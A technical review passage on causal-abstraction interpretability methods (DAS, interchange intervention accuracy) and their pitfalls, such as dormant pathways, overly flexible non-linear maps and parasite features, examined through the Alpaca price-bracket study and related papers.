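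The two probes use the same technique in different places, so comparing them shows how much it helps to know where the checks are. Knowing this added nothing to the score on the original prompts and 0.066 after the change of symbol. Most of the improvement came from the simulation itself, and its size depended on how the output was scored. Counterfactual simulation reached 0.856 when scored on the "yes" or "no" in the model's reply, but only 0.624 when scored on the probabilities of the reply's first tokens. The ordinary probe coped much better with typos in the prompt than with the change of symbol, scoring 0.840 against 0.862 for the probe on the checks.

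Across Huang and colleagues' five tasks, subspaces with higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but some in early layers had high IIA and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes those variables correctly whether or not its final answer is right. A boundary check can therefore be causally important without explaining why the model fails.

### Exact comparison or rough cues?

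"The price is above the lower bound" is either true or false, but a model might compute it with a crude method. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, in which Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models had to decide which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. An exact method would convert both lengths to the same unit and compare them. The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart and much less so when they were close.

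Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly each model preferred one answer to the other. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the true ratio of the two lengths explained 69% of the variation in preference overall, but only 2% when the lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. Two crude cues, which number is bigger and which unit is bigger, explained 82% overall and 76% in the close cases. The models tended to go wrong when these cues conflicted, as they do for 110 cm and 1.2 m.

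They also ran DAS with two variables, the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, both on a logarithmic scale. IIA was between 0.88 and 0.96 in the four layers for which they give exact figures, and higher than for an algorithm that first converts each length to a common scale. This supports the view that the model keeps numbers and units apart. It is not evidence for crude cues, however, because adding the two differences gives the exact answer. The evidence that the comparison is rough comes from the predictions of the model's preferences. (A version of Qwen3 that reasons in writing before it answers often does convert the units explicitly, so these results apply to immediate answers.)

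Alpaca's comparisons could also be approximate, though the same two cues can't be the cause, because prices in dollars have no conflicting units. Wu and colleagues drew prices at random and reported one score for each algorithm, without separating prices near a bound from those far away. A model that compared amounts only approximately would make most of its mistakes near the bounds and could still score about as well as Alpaca did.

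## Does a high score show that the model uses the variable?

Boundless DAS learns its rotation by training on the counterfactual output, so a high IIA could reflect that training more than Alpaca itself. Wu and colleagues added two controls after reviewers raised this concern. In the first, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one. At layer 10 and token 75, IIA for the two-boundary algorithm fell from 0.83 to 0.53, so copying an arbitrary part of the hidden state isn't enough to produce the high score. But this control doesn't test whether gradient descent might find a rotation that produces a high IIA from information unrelated to the variable.

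To test this, *Interpretability at Scale* ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B with random weights, which gets almost no price prompts right. Depending on the token, IIA after training ranged from 0% to 69%, while always giving the most common answer would score 66%. The method had found directions that make the network answer "yes" or "no", but not directions that determine which of the two it gives. It could also find directions that push the network towards "dog" and "give".

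The alignment from the random network scored 0% on every transfer test, and a second random network with a different seed also scored 0%. Alpaca scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on its transfer tests. This is why Wu and colleagues rely on transfer as their main evidence. They expect very large models to contain more of this accidental structure, so a good score on familiar prompts can't rule it out, but there is no reason to expect accidental structure to still work with a new bracket or new answer words.

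A high score that survives a change of prompt is probably not an accident. This is weaker evidence that Alpaca uses the variable, because structure that exists in Alpaca but isn't used for this task could also produce a score that survives the change. A trained network presumably has far more of this unused structure than a random one.

### Dormant pathways

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how a swap can produce the right output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their toy example has three hidden units, which hold *x*, 0 and *x* for an input *x*. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals *x* and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

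Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and the swap copies the direction halfway between the first and second units.

1. The hidden state is (1, 0, 1) in the base run and (5, 0, 5) in the source run.
2. The two runs differ by 4 on the first unit and by nothing on the second. The swap spreads this difference over both units and adds 2 to each.
3. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

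This is the counterfactual output, the same one that copying the third unit would have produced, but the third unit still holds 1. The swap took the information about the source from the first unit and changed the output through the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given text in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model has to supply the name "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model relies on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 (the part of the layer that processes each token separately) contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position inside that MLP and another in the hidden state after layer 8. They then removed from each direction the part that doesn't affect the next step of the computation.

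| What the swap copies | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| Hidden state: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Hidden state: same direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Hidden state: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

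A drop of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer prefers either name. Without the unread part, the MLP direction loses most of its effect, as the toy example would suggest, while the hidden-state direction keeps most of its own. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in hidden states, because everything earlier layers compute for a token must pass through them.

The Alpaca study did search there, which gives it some protection. But the hidden state at token 75 is not a bottleneck for the whole prompt, because Alpaca's final token can also receive information from other tokens.

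Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion" and regarded such cases as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. They considered a direction that flips 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, whereas IIA in Alpaca was around 85%. The drop in preference can mislead, because a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a drop of about 50%, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share one signal, so a component that reliably moves the preference halfway matters.

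The reply also criticized the test of removing the unread part. In the toy network, even the third unit has an unread part, because raising it by 2 while lowering the second unit by 1 leaves the output unchanged. With that part removed, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit would fail the test even though it is the one direction that really carries the value.

The output is 1.8 only if the shortened direction is not rescaled. Makelov and colleagues define swaps along directions of length 1, and rescaling to that length brings the output back to 5. But the halfway direction also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, the halfway direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine direction does. So the test can't distinguish the genuine direction from the halfway one in the toy network. The evidence against the MLP direction has to come from GPT-2 itself, where copying the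 whole MLP does nothing useful and DAS finds working directions even after random matrices replace the MLP's weights.

Both sides experimented on GPT-2 models, so neither tested Alpaca's subspaces for dormant parts. The high scores and the choice of hidden states make dormant parts a less likely explanation for Alpaca's results, but they don't rule it out.

### Maps that can fit anything

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that every network that solves a task then matches every algorithm for that task, under these main assumptions:

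- The possible inputs are countable, and no two of them share a hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Since every input has its own hidden state, a complicated enough map can in effect identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and construct a hidden state that leads to that answer. The map is then carrying out the algorithm itself, so even a perfect IIA gives no information about the network.

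Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used the task with Mary and John on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. Non-linear maps gave models with random weights an IIA of 100% at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The 410-million model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map aligned the model almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

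The Alpaca study therefore relies heavily on restricting the map to rotations, which are too simple to look up each input separately. This restriction requires the researchers to assume that Alpaca stores its variables along directions in the hidden state. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more believable but say that they can't justify this intuition formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes score higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps may partly learn the task too. The left-boundary algorithm scored higher than Alpaca's own accuracy, and we can't tell from the score alone whether the map had learned part of the task or the swaps had corrected some of Alpaca's mistakes.

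Testing whether an alignment transfers to new inputs also helps answer this question. When Sutter and colleagues tested a non-linear map on names absent from its training data, IIA was low, but IIA for Alpaca's alignments stayed high on a bracket absent from theirs.

Even a restricted map may fit more than one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that many algorithms can align with the same network, as Sutter and colleagues note. This is harmless for Alpaca's two boundary algorithms, which agree with each other. An algorithm that fit but contradicted them would be a bigger problem, and the Alpaca study tested only two other algorithms.

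### Detecting one thing and steering another

Maps much simpler than Sutter and colleagues' non-linear ones can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden state with two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some feature and one that steers the output. If a map joins the two directions, swapping the resulting "parasite feature" changes the output as if the model used the original feature to decide.

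This resembles the dormant pathway but requires weaker conditions. The first direction can carry information that the model uses for something else, and the second can be active in ordinary runs.

Their first experiment used a rule that English doesn't have, under which Pythia-1B had to follow a masculine subject with a singular verb and a feminine subject with a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The map was a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on two coordinates, and the swap copied one of them. After training, swapping that coordinate gave the subject's gender strong control over the verb's number. At layer 4, where the effect was strongest, the inputs separated along one diagonal of the two-dimensional space and the outputs along the other. When the researchers trained the same kind of map on real subject-verb agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions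 that produced their own outputs.

The second experiment is more worrying because the variable was plausible. Llama-3.1 8B added two-digit numbers, and the variable was the carry from the ones column. Plain DAS had reached only 65% on this variable at its best layer in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, copying "no carry" from the source into the base should change the base's answer from 91 to 81. The slightly wider map succeeded at this, especially at layer 20, but its two-dimensional space had the same crossed pattern as the gender example.

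Sutter and colleagues then deleted both dimensions and let the model add as usual. Accuracy went from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model evidently doesn't need this subspace to add. (They caution that other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so the result is strong evidence and not proof.)

Rotations fared better in both experiments. They had some effect on the verb but couldn't align either variable consistently. Sutter and colleagues proved that parasite features exist for invertible linear maps whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and the other affects the output strongly enough. Their theorem for rotations requires stricter conditions.

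A swap in a rotated space can turn at most half of a difference along one direction into movement along a perpendicular one. In the toy network, a difference of 4 became a movement of 2, and the output reached 5 only because the dormant unit had a weight of 2. A general linear map can also stretch the space, which can amplify the movement by any amount.

Alpaca's alignments are rotations, so neither experiment reproduces its situation. But the price task is poorly suited to detecting a parasite. A subspace that detected whether the price is above the lower bound (the left check), and pushed the answer towards "Yes" or "No" when that value changed, would get all nine combinations of base and source right, even if Alpaca never used the check to reach its answer. A price below the lower bound is always below the upper bound too, so changing the left check from false to true should always give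 "Yes". Changing it from true to false should always give "No", and leaving it unchanged should leave the answer unchanged.

The transfer tests might not expose it either, because a general push towards agreement could work for any bracket and for "True" as well as "Yes". Deleting the subspace, as Sutter and colleagues did for the carry, would be more informative. If Alpaca could still judge prices just as well, the subspace would probably not be part of its usual method.

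### Effects larger than those of the whole state

In the GPT-2 results above, one learned direction flipped 74.8% of answers, while copying the entire hidden state flipped only 54.8%. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching on CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks. They show that DAS can score higher for a reason other than isolating the variable more cleanly.

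For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a hidden state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, the source exceeds the base by 1 on the first and matches it on the second, and the output rises equally with either. Copying everything raises the output by 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between the first axis and the direction of steepest rise raises the output by 1.207, and copying the remainder lowers it by 0.207. If the output depended only on the second coordinate, copying everything would do nothing, but copying the component along the direction halfway between the two axes would still raise the output by 0.5, as in the dormant pathway case.

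DAS tends to select such directions because cross-entropy, the loss that Boundless DAS also uses, keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this across 14 models at the last hidden state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, DAS with cross-entropy moved the output 3.0 times as far as whole-state patching did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input rather than to maximise its own effect. DAS with cross-entropy also had a larger effect than whole-state patching at most locations inside the networks, including some where whole-state patching had no significant effect.

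IIA can hide this excess because it depends only on which answer the model gives. If copying the whole state already changes the answer, copying a subspace gets the same score even when its effect is three times as large.

Wu and colleagues report no whole-state comparison for Alpaca. Running one over all their test pairs would be misleading because the hidden state at token 75 probably contains the results of both checks. Copying the whole state would tend to transfer the source's final answer, which is the wrong result for a left-check swap in three of the nine combinations.

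A fairer comparison would use pairs that differ only in the left check, such as prices of 1.50 and 4.00 with the same bounds of 2.50 and 7.50. Copying either the whole state or just the learned subspace for the check should then turn "No" into "Yes". If both worked at the same locations, that would be evidence that Alpaca passes the check through them. If only the learned subspace worked, its effect would probably come from the training used to find it. The comparison might also explain why, in Wu's tutorial, a swap at token 80 usually determined the answer even though token 75 still held the base prompt's value.

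### Which prompts does a score of 0.86 cover?

An average IIA doesn't show whether the alignment is slightly unreliable on all prompts or works on some and fails on others. Puyin and colleagues (2026) examine which inputs an imperfect alignment holds for, and divide the inputs according to whether their values are interchangeable.

For the two-boundary algorithm's 0.86, a simple calculation gives an idea of the possible size of such a group. Suppose that swaps always work when both prompts belong to the group, and otherwise succeed half the time. If the group contains a share *g* of all prompts, then

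IIA = *g*² + (1 − *g*²) / 2,

and an IIA of 0.86 gives a *g* of about 0.85. If the other swaps succeeded 65% of the time, *g* would be about 0.77.

The group does not simply consist of the prompts Alpaca answers correctly, although the first figure happens to equal Alpaca's accuracy. When Wu and colleagues tested only those prompts, IIA rose just to 0.88, so something other than Alpaca's wrong answers must account for most of the failures. The shortcut that Huang and colleagues noticed in Llama 3 is one possible cause. Sorting the existing test pairs by the position of the source price would show whether the failures come mainly from right-check swaps whose source price is below its bracket, as they would if Alpaca used that shortcut.
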